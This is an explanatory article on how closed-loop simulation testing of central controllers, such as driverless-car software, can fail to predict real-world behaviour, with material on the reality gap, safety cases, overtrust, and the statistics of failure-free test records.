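# Trusting a central AI controller after years of simulation: how simulation testing can fail to predict real behaviour

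## What closed-loop simulation tests and what a clean record claims

A central controller is a single software component that receives a system's sensor data and decides all its actions. Driverless cars, spacecraft and automated factories can work this way. A faulty controller can wreck the machine or kill people, so engineers usually test controllers first in closed-loop simulation. A computer model stands in for the machine and its surroundings, the controller's commands change that modelled world, and the changes determine what the controller senses next. Such tests are cheap, repeatable and harmless, and engineers can run many at once. Some controllers go through years of simulated operation before they move anything physical. If nothing goes wrong, someone has to decide how much that clean record justifies trusting the controller with a real machine.

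### The loop and its parts

In cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller uses the difference, called the error, to set the throttle. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, a term that MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, also explains with a car's speed. The plant here is the car, but in a chemical works it would be the pumps, valves and tanks. The throttle is an actuator, the part through which the controller acts on the plant.

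That return path lets the controller cope with things its designers did not know. Course slides from the University of Illinois list hills, wind and imprecise models of engines and tyres among the problems with driving a car using preset throttle commands. A controller that keeps measuring the speed can correct for a hill that isn't on any map. But Astrom (2006), in a draft textbook written with Richard Murray, warned that badly applied feedback can produce oscillations or even runaway behaviour, and that simple cause-and-effect reasoning fails when the parts of a loop influence each other. Engineers therefore have to run the loop, because inspecting the controller's commands one at a time is not enough.

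The central controller of a driverless car decides when to steer, brake, change lanes and give way, so a single misreading of the scene can make all of those decisions wrong. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), a study of how carmakers arrange a vehicle's electronics, describes a central computer as a single point of failure that designers must address, for example with redundant hardware and software. According to the study, centralisation can also improve safety by shortening the time a car needs to detect a fault and reach a safe state. A spare computer protects against a burnt-out chip, but it will make the same bad decision as the main one if it runs the same software.

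A flaw in the software also reaches every machine that runs it, whereas a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) described a recall of 3,791 robotaxis after an empty one encountered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road; the cars could slow down for standing water and still fail to stop. According to regulators, all the recalled vehicles had the defect. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. These recalls are evidence of how far a software flaw spreads, but not of what Waymo had or hadn't simulated.

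### Once round a simulated loop

Suppose a simulated car is approaching a parked van. One trip round the loop goes like this:

1. The simulator works out what the car's sensors would register from its present position and sends the controller a camera image, distance readings and a speed.
2. The controller processes these data and issues commands, say a little left steering and light braking.
3. The simulator applies the commands to its model of the car's mass, tyres and brakes, and computes where the car will be a fraction of a second later.
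4. The simulator also moves the other road users, some of them in response to what the car has just done.
5. The simulator produces new sensor data from the new position, and the controller acts on those.

In an open-loop test, engineers play the controller a fixed recording and compare its output with, for instance, what a human driver did at that moment. The controller's commands do not affect the next frame of the recording. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, make the same distinction, under which only a closed-loop environment takes the actions of the tested element into account.

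The difference matters because small errors accumulate in a closed loop. Suppose a controller holds a heading half a degree too far to the left. In an open-loop test, every frame comes from a car that a human kept in the middle of its lane, so the error stays at half a degree. In a closed loop at 20 metres per second, the car drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second. After five seconds it is nearly 90 centimetres off course, with a view of the road that the recording never contained. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls this the snowball effect and offers it as a possible explanation for why the two kinds of test disagree.

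Open-loop and closed-loop results do not always differ by much. The same paper compared published scores for driving software on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. Multiplying the NAVSIM scores for collisions, staying on the drivable surface and making progress gave nearly the same ranking as Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order). However, only eight methods had complete scores on both, and Bench2Drive is itself a simulation, so the agreement is between two computer tests.

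Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving software, notes that they often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the opposite side from the one the human driver chose. It recommends using both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Closed-loop testing is valuable because it exposes the controller to the consequences of its own mistakes. But the simulator generates those consequences, and the survey lists simulator dynamics among the factors that affect a closed-loop score.

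### Which parts are real

Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with physical equipment. In software-in-the-loop testing, everything except the controller software is simulated, and the software runs on an ordinary computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the physical control computer, with its inputs and outputs connected to a simulator. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives using simulated sensor data. Mixed-reality testing adds virtual objects to the data from the vehicle's own sensors.

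Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn that these names do not specify which components of a test are real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, their systematic mapping of 235 studies, divides a test into six parts and classifies each separately. The table applies this division to the usual form of each arrangement.

| Part of the test | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
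|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road, weather, light) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real, often with virtual additions |
| Actors (other road users) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Virtual, real or both |
| Perception (sensors and their data) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real data with virtual objects added |
| Localisation (the vehicle's position and state) | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
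| Actuation (steering, brakes, vehicle motion) | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Control hardware (the computer that runs the controller) | Ordinary computer | Real | Real | Real |

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built all the arrangements except hardware-in-the-loop around the same small model car and drove it on indoor tracks. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the simulator generated all the sensor data, the driving software turned the data into commands, and the physical car carried them out. Infrared cameras tracked the car 100 times a second, and the simulator moved its virtual car to the matching position before generating the next data.

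For mixed reality, the simulator drew only selected objects, and the researchers' software laid them over the car's own camera image. For depth data, the software kept the closer reading at each point, so a virtual box could hide a real wall. The label "real vehicle" could also mislead, because the driving software ran on a workstation instead of a computer in the car, even in the fully physical runs. This kept the delays comparable across arrangements.

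A test can also use real data without a physical run. When engineers replay a recording of actual traffic, no vehicles physically move, and the recorded drivers cannot react to the controller.

### What a simulator can get wrong

A simulator is a set of equations and a program that solves them, and either can be at fault. For cruise control the central equation might be

$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = F - cv^2 - mg\sin\theta$$

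where $v$ is the car's speed, $m$ its mass, $F$ the force from the engine, $c$ a drag coefficient, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta$ the slope of the road. Verifying the simulator means checking that the program solves this equation correctly. Engineers look for bugs and, for instance, halve the time step to see whether the computed speed changes. Validating the simulator means checking that the equation fits the car and the road, by comparing its predictions with physical measurements. The definition in the EU regulation ties validation to the intended use of the tool, and rightly: a model that predicts braking well on dry asphalt may be useless on ice.

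A simulator can pass every verification check and still give misleading results. Suppose the controller, near the set speed, commands an acceleration proportional to the speed error $e$, with a constant $K$ of 2 per second, and the simulated engine responds instantly. Then $de/dt = -Ke(t)$, and the error shrinks by 86% every second in every run, no matter how many years the simulation covers.

If the physical engine responds after a delay $\tau$, the error follows $de/dt = -Ke(t-\tau)$. A standard result in control theory is that this error dies away only if $K\tau$ is less than $\pi/2$, about 1.57. With a delay of one second, $K\tau$ is 2, and the car's speed swings above and below the target by more each time, until the throttle reaches its limits. These numbers are crude, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The missing delay is a model error, meaning a fixed mistake or omission in the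 simulator, so running more simulations does not average it out.

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding physical run. To observe it directly, engineers need a matched run, in which they run the same scenario both ways and compare the outcomes. The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues describes two ways the gap can make a test result misleading. False confidence occurs when the simulator shows no failure but the physical system fails, as with the throttle delay. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in the simulator, and it leads engineers to try to fix a fault the physical system doesn't have.

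A clean record contains no failures, so it contains no false alarms. Each run is either a correct pass or a case of false confidence, in which the controller passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and the record does not show which. Repeating the runs does not help, because the repeats use the same simulator.

Regulators treat simulation evidence with some caution. The EU regulation does not allow approval to rest solely on computer simulations, and it requires the authority to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of those rules but did not change these requirements. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

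### From a clean record to a safe release

The case for release usually comes down to one inference. The controller caused no harmful event in $N$ simulated hours, and therefore it will cause few in real operation. Statistics can support the step from $N$ clean hours to a low rate of harm inside the simulator, if $N$ is large enough. Getting from there to the physical world takes three premises:

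1. The simulator contains the hazards that matter.
2. It samples conditions as often as they really occur.
3. The controller in the simulator is the same one that will be released.

A little notation shows where each premise enters. Let $p(c)$ be the share of operating hours spent in condition $c$, and let $h(c)$ be the expected number of harmful events per hour in that condition. The overall rate of harm is then

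$$r = \sum_c p(c)\,h(c).$$

The simulator has its own $p$ and $h$. Its $h$ is wrong if hazards are missing or badly modelled, and its $p$ is wrong if the mix of conditions is off. Because $h$ is specific to a controller, changing the controller can change $h$ in every condition at once.

As a hypothetical example, if deep standing water appears in one operating hour in 10,000, and the controller causes one harmful event per ten such hours, then water accounts for one harmful event per 100,000 hours of operation. A simulator without water will show none of these events, however long it runs. To reproduce the hazard, simulated water has to affect the sensors and tyres roughly as real water does, not just look like a puddle.

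Suppose instead that the water is perfectly modelled but appears in only one simulated hour in a million. The simulator will then produce one harmful event per 10 million hours, a rate a hundred times too low. Simulating conditions as often as they really occur is easily confused with covering them all. The EU regulation sensibly calls for test cases that sufficiently cover the scenarios, parameters and environmental influences, but a test set can include every condition and still have the proportions wrong. Running each of a thousand scenarios once, for example, does not give an hourly rate of harm. Engineers who deliberately over-represent dangerous situations can correct for this by reweighting the results, provided they know how common those situations really are.

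Over years of testing, it becomes hard to establish that the controller tested is the one released. Engineers fix bugs, retrain components and adjust settings, so most of a long record may belong to earlier versions. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that software changes can require renewed evidence. Even the EU's definition of software-in-the-loop testing refers to software "very close to the final one". After the flooding incident, Fox Business reported, Waymo changed its weather-related controls and maps the same day. The change was reasonable, but it meant that the fleet was now running a different system from the one behind its earlier record. The same version can also behave differently on a slower computer, because it sends its commands later, and a late command can make a stable loop oscillate.

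## Why engineers come to trust a controller with a long simulation record

Engineers have good reasons to take a simulation record seriously. They can simulate a child running out between parked cars five thousand times, starting the child a little further along the kerb on each run, which they couldn't do with a real child. If the controller brakes late, they can change one line of code and replay exactly the same scene to see whether the fault has gone. They couldn't repeat the scene as exactly on a test track, because the light and the temperature of the tyres would change between attempts.

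Much of the trust also comes from debugging. A team that has run a controller in simulation for three years has usually watched it fail many times, traced the failures and fixed them. Many of those defects would have mattered on the road too. A sign error in the steering code, for example, turns a physical car the wrong way just as it does a simulated one. Fixing these defects has therefore improved the controller. But the list of failures includes only defects that the simulator could reveal, and as the list shrinks, the team may treat it as a measure of how many defects remain in total.

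### Controllers that worked on hardware

The best argument for trusting simulation is that some controllers trained in it have gone on to work on physical machines. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines very hot gas with magnets. A tokamak normally needs several controllers working together, but this single network read more than 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

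The network learned by trial and error on up to 5,000 copies of a simulator running in parallel, usually for one to three days. The researchers then ran it on a tokamak in Lausanne without further tuning. They wanted the electric current in the plasma to stay within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's outline within 2 centimetres. Over the first test, typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Another network, trained the same way, kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

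Degrave and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to several precautions. They measured the machine's delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets and built them into the simulator, so it included the kind of delay missing from the cruise-control example. They varied the plasma's pressure and resistivity, among other things, over ranges taken from past experiments. Where they knew the simulator described the physics badly, they ended the simulated run early and penalised the network, so it learned to avoid those conditions.

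All of this required physical data from the same tokamak. The first test lasted only about a second and began after a conventional controller had created the plasma and handed over control. A few successes of that length prove that transfer is possible, but they aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for a machine that has to run for months.

Drone racing is a cruder test, because the result is a win or a loss. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies itself using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The team trained its control software in simulation, then raced it against three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races (5 of 9, 4 of 7 and 6 of 9 against the three pilots) and set the fastest time by half a second.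 Eight of its ten losses came from collisions, four with the other drone and four with a gate.

Swift needed data from real flights as well as simulation. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a controller optimised purely in simulation performs poorly on a physical drone unless engineers account for the differences between the two. So they flew an early version round the track while external cameras recorded its true position. They used these flights to identify errors in the simulator's model of the drone's motion and in the drone's estimates of its own position. The motion errors were largely repeatable and the position errors were random, so the researchers modelled them separately, added both models to the simulator and trained the software further. After this training, a change in the lighting could still make the perception system fail.

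Traditional controllers, including ones that plan the path in advance, did as well as Swift or better in idealised tests, with simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position. Their performance collapsed when those assumptions no longer held. A team that compared the two designs only in idealised tests might well have chosen a traditional controller.

Both of these teams corrected their simulators with measurements from the machine they were about to control, so their results are a poor precedent for a controller whose simulator nobody has compared with the real plant. Researchers are also more likely to publish successful transfers from simulation than failed ones, so the published examples can't show how often transfer succeeds.

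### What practitioners report

Many people who test driverless cars say that simulators have limits. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people in the field using a 107-question questionnaire. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept the 90 best complete ones and added 10 from a pilot. Of the respondents, 59% worked at research institutes, and most had between one and five years' experience in this kind of testing. The sample is small and leans towards academia, and people who finish 107 questions may not be typical.

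Among the industry practitioners surveyed, 53% focused on real-world testing, while 62% of the academics used simulation platforms. Liao and colleagues suggest cost and safety as likely reasons for the difference. Citing an earlier publication rather than their own survey, they also write that most practitioners still rely on closed-loop simulation before deployment because physical testing is expensive and complicated.

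Of the follow-up responses, 50.68% mentioned the concern that simulation may miss real-world conditions such as changes in lighting and sensor noise. That percentage fits 37 of 73 responses, but the paper reports 27 follow-up participants, so it is unclear how many people raised this concern. Half is a large share, but the researchers had asked most of these people directly about the shortcomings of their methods, so it doesn't mean that half of all practitioners distrust their simulators.

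The ratings are more favourable than the comments. Only 5% of people who tested whole systems built from separate modules said their methods sometimes fell short of requirements. People who tested control modules, which turn a planned path into steering and braking, were less satisfied, with 12% disagreeing that their tests were adequate and nobody fully agreeing. Some of them wanted more precise models of how the vehicle moves.

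One respondent also doubted clean results themselves, saying that "a good metric does not equal a good driving performance." A car can keep its collision rate low in testing by braking hard all the time, and then get hit from behind on a real road. The simulation record won't show this problem if the simulated drivers behind the car all react perfectly.

These answers make it unlikely that engineers overtrust simulation simply because they don't know about the reality gap. Someone can acknowledge the gap in a survey and still approve a release on simulated evidence, perhaps because nobody has paid for anything better.

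### Simulated hours and field hours

A thousand simulations running at normal speed add up to a year of operation in under nine hours, and to ten years in less than four days. A report that "the controller has run for ten years without an accident" may therefore describe less than four days of testing, though it sounds like a service record. An hour in the field can bring hazards that the simulator lacks, such as mud on a sensor or a part that a mechanic has fitted wrongly.

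The length of each run matters too. The simulated runs used to train the tokamak controller lasted at most a second, which suited a test of about that length. A year of simulation made up of one-second runs contains about 31.5 million starts, but no run shows what happens after the first second. For a chemical plant, such a record would be nearly useless as evidence about a valve that clogs over six weeks, or a small timing error that builds up until somebody restarts the software.

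Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, list among the open questions whether a billion-mile test drive would be efficient, necessary or sufficient to demonstrate a vehicle's safety. If experts are unsure about real miles, simulated miles can hardly settle whether a vehicle is safe. The argument here is based on what the simulated hours contain, not on an experiment showing engineers confusing simulated miles with real ones, so it doesn't establish how often they do.

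### Experiments on operators and bystanders

Psychologists have run experiments on people who trust machines too much, though those people were doing different jobs from the engineers here. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, when your job is to monitor it, because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people several tasks at once, including watching an automated system for failures. People missed more failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

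In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey likewise concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, so experience does little to prevent it.

An operator watches a process live, whereas an engineer judging a simulation record can usually take a week over it and go back to the logs. Even so, suppose an engineer has code to write before lunch and receives a report each morning on 20,000 overnight runs, all marked as passed. After 300 such mornings, the engineer will probably skim the report. This is a fairly safe extrapolation from operators to engineers, and the 1993 result suggests a simple remedy, which is to have somebody do nothing but look for failures for part of the week.

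The best-known experiment on overtrust of robots is more dramatic but tells us less about engineers. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot led 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some cases it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, and an experimenter told several volunteers that it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

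All 26 volunteers followed the robot, according to the abstract of the conference paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016), although half had just seen it perform badly. (The university's account gives a larger number, which appears to include further small groups, such as those who heard that the robot had broken down.) Some volunteers followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture, although others began to question it at that point. The researchers suspected that people under time pressure had come to treat the robot as an authority figure.

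The experiment shows that people sometimes ignore a machine's record, but it offers little support for the claim that a good record misleads engineers. The volunteers were in a smoky corridor and trusted a robot that had performed badly. Engineers deciding on a release face no such emergency, and they tend to trust a controller because it has performed well.

The same research group had already tested this in virtual environments, where people did not follow the faulty robot, so the simulated study had predicted the wrong behaviour. *The Development of Overtrust*, a later paper on trust in robots, suggests a possible reason, which is that a feeling of real danger may raise trust and no one feels it in front of a screen. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over to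 real emergencies, and that they should back up simulated experiments with physical ones. The smoke experiment, which Wagner worked on, was itself staged.

### Evidence from engineering organisations

Studies of engineering organisations look directly at engineers, but most of them look back at a single disaster, so it is hard to tell how often the same habits do no harm.

In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, which Leveson (2011) defines in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* as an argument for why a system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that many of the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety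 case largely as paperwork. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety".

The Nimrod case is about as close as the evidence comes to engineers relying on a long clean record. That record came from 30 years of real flying, and it still misled people. A team relying on years of simulation has weaker evidence but faces the same temptation to trust it.

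Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is a well-known critic of safety cases, which are documents arguing that a system is safe. Part of her concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If a manager asks an engineer to argue that a controller gives way to pedestrians, the engineer will collect the 40,000 runs in which it did. Perhaps nobody is assigned to look for ways in which the simulated pedestrians are too predictable. This is a plausible account of how people write safety cases, but it isn't based on measurements of engineers writing them about simulations.

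Leveson also made the bolder claim that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson singled out this claim for scrutiny in a review of Leveson's paper. The comparison looks weak because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any system of safety documentation.

Organisations can also get used to warning signs. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and it became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She described careful professionals following their own procedures.

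Her engineers were judging physical hardware. The same drift is easier in simulation, because the team can blame the simulator. If the estimated position of a simulated car jumps by half a metre for two frames, someone can call it a false alarm caused by the simulator, and may well be right. After the fortieth jump, the team may add a filter that removes the jumps from the report, which then looks clean even if they continue. It is worth asking for the list of failures the team decided not to count before trusting a clean record.

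For *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009), Sherry Turkle studied people who worked with simulations, including architects, engineers and scientists. She found that the more they worked inside a simulation, the harder it became to keep doubting it. Some older practitioners worried that younger colleagues would lose the feel for materials that lets an engineer recognise when a computed answer is absurd. Her evidence comes from observations and interviews, which don't show how often immersion led anyone to approve something unsafe. Immersion can also give people reasons to doubt a model, because those who work with it every day learn its faults better than anyone else.

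### What independent review can correct

Defenders of safety cases have a good reply to much of this. A critic has nothing to challenge in the statement "It has run for four years," but engineers writing a safety case have to claim that the simulator contains the hazards that matter. A reviewer who knows about flooded roads can then ask to see the runs with water in them. An outside reviewer hasn't spent years on the project and has less reason to want it to pass. If the reviewer's only task is to find faults, the conditions that produce complacency are mostly absent too.

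Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety researchers, take a middle position that seems about right. They accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases, but reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the claim that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. They also acknowledge that the benefits of safety cases remain largely untested. Practitioners report more ordinary problems. At the workshop that Correa-Jullian and colleagues documented, Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF presented interviews with 36 experts from 18 companies. The pitfalls in those interviews included documentation, poor communication and the argumentation itself.

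Formal independence is not enough, however. Haddon-Cave criticised the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, for failing to check the work properly before supporting it. Developers can also ignore a reviewer who does the job well, as those of the NASA spacecraft DART did when they rejected expert advice. Reviewers therefore need the power to delay a release, and an acceptance standard that the team agreed to before seeing the results.

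Reviewers also need evidence from outside the simulator. A careful reviewer with full access to the logs can find skimmed reports, filtered anomalies and one-sided arguments, but not a wrong tyre model, because every log comes from a simulation that uses that model. To find that kind of error, the reviewer has to be able to order physical measurements and choose which conditions to test.

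## How to work out what a simulation record can prove

How much physical testing a reviewer should order depends partly on what the simulated hours have already settled, and some short arithmetic helps here. Suppose harmful events occur independently, at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is

$$P(\text{no events}) = e^{-rN}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when $rN = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. After $N$ clean hours, the 95% upper bound on the hourly rate is therefore about

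$$r_{\max} = \frac{3}{N}.$$

Under the rule of three, a thousand hours without an event give an upper bound of 3 events per thousand hours at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 events per thousand hours.

The 95% means that a controller with a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through $N$ hours without an event. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what the engineers already knew about the controller. A controller that causes one event every $N$ hours on average still has a 37% chance of getting through $N$ hours without one. The rule also assumes that the team didn't test many controllers and report only one that happened to have no events.

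### Similar runs count for less

The runs have to be independent, but simulated runs often aren't. If a simulator has no randomness, a thousand replays of one scene all give the same result, so together they count as one piece of evidence. Small variations in the scene add only a little more, because a controller that brakes in time for a child two metres along the kerb will almost certainly do so for a child at 2.01 metres.

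Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the runs come in groups of $m$ similar ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then $N$ runs are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a team produces ten million one-hour runs by varying each of 10,000 scenarios a thousand times. With a correlation of only 0.1, the ten million hours are worth about 99,000, and the upper bound on the rate becomes a hundred times higher. A clean record gives no direct estimate of $\rho$, since it has no failures that could cluster. Engineers can get some idea of it from near misses, or from how failures clustered in earlier versions of the controller.

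Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled software in which one failure can make the next more likely, and asked how confident a cautious assessor should be after a series of tests without a failure. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants assurance that it fails at most once in 10,000. Failure-free tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but if the assessor suspects at all that the outcomes are positively correlated, further failure-free tests eventually lower it.

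A very long series of tests without a failure may mean that the tests are too easy, or that the software that checks the results is missing failures. If every simulated road is dry, for example, that alone can determine all ten million results. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, so an engineer with better information need not become less confident. But they also show that a few failures can leave an assessor more confident than no failures would. Engineers can get some of the same reassurance by planting a known fault in a copy of the controller and checking that the tests report it.

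### Modelled hazards and missing hazards

Now suppose the team really does have ten million independent, clean simulated hours. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 events per 10 million hours, but this applies to the rate inside the simulator. The physical rate has two parts:

$$r_{\text{real}} = r_{\text{modelled}} + r_{\text{missing}}.$$

The modelled part covers harmful events that the simulator reproduces about as often as they really happen. The missing part covers everything else, including hazards that nobody put into the simulator or that it makes too mild to cause a failure. The simulation record bounds only the modelled part.

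Suppose the part of the event rate that the simulation leaves out is 1 per 10,000 hours. That is more than 300 times the team's bound on the modelled part. Running ten times as many simulations would lower the bound to 3 per 100 million hours, but the physical rate would still be about 1 per 10,000 hours.

A short physical trial probably won't reveal the problem either. The chance of getting through 2,000 physical hours without an event is $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. The team would then have clean records from both simulation and the physical trial for a controller that would cause about 88 harmful events a year on a hundred machines running continuously.

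| Clean physical hours | 95% upper bound on the hourly rate | Chance of a clean trial if the missing part is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | Practically none |

To show that the missing part is below 1 in a million, the team needs about 3 million physical hours without an event. That would take one machine 342 years, or a hundred machines about three and a half years. If one event occurs, the team needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

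These physical hours bound the total rate, which covers hazards missing from the simulation, so the ten million simulated hours do not change that bound. Simulation still helps engineers find faults cheaply, and they can sometimes combine simulated and physical runs in one estimate if they have measured how well the two agree.

### The classic limits

In 1993, long before driverless cars, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The software must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

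Computing has since become much cheaper. A hundred thousand simulations, each running at ten times normal speed, would complete 10 billion hours in about 14 months. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could speed things up much, because control software tends to use all the computing power it has, but running many simulations in parallel largely avoids that problem. Their limit is therefore weaker for hazards that the simulation models, but as strict as it was in 1993 for hazards that it leaves out, because a real aircraft can't be run at ten times normal speed.

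Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They imagined an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this assessor, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives a probability of one half. A program that has run cleanly for a thousand hours has even odds of running cleanly for another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To have even odds of running cleanly for a billion hours, it must first do so for a billion hours of testing.

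The billion-hour target comes from the usual requirement for airliners, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a critical system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

The two researchers advised designing machines that rely less on software. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time barred claims that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The researchers recommended keeping safety functions in simple, separate subsystems, and criticised plans to put all of an aircraft's software on a few large computers. The same criticism applies to a central controller, unless something simpler can stop the machine when the controller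 goes wrong.

Adding a backup program can make test results misleading, however. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. If the programs share a mistake, the true figure might be once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case, so testers could wrongly conclude that programs with a shared mistake fail independently.

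For cars the target is less extreme. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is below the benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough for a useful bound on the injury rate.

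Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a low death rate by test driving before release. That still looks right, but their estimate in years assumes a fleet of a hundred cars. A fleet as large as Waymo's 4,488 robotaxis could in theory drive 275 million miles in 102 days. But by the time a fleet was that large, the public would already be riding in it, and the software would have to stay unchanged for all 102 days.

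By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and simulated more than 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). If the 10 billion simulated miles contained no deaths, the rule of three would put the simulated death rate at least 36 times below the human rate, but 20 million real miles without a death would show only that the real death rate was at most about 14 times the human rate.

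### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually know more about a controller than its test results. They may know that a simple emergency brake backs it up, or that similar designs have worked well. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test results, and Zhao and colleagues used it to respond to the RAND report.

The method needs only a limited statement of belief, for example that the car has a 90% chance of being at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. It then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. If there are no deaths in testing, that means assuming that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car that misses it is only just worse than the limit the assessor wants to prove.

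Let $\theta$ be the initial confidence that the car meets the goal, $\epsilon$ the death rate at the goal and $p$ the death rate at the limit. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are approximately

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\epsilon)n}.$$

95% confidence requires odds of at least 19 to 1. If $\theta$ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1, and showing that the car is as safe as a human driver takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If $\theta$ is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles.

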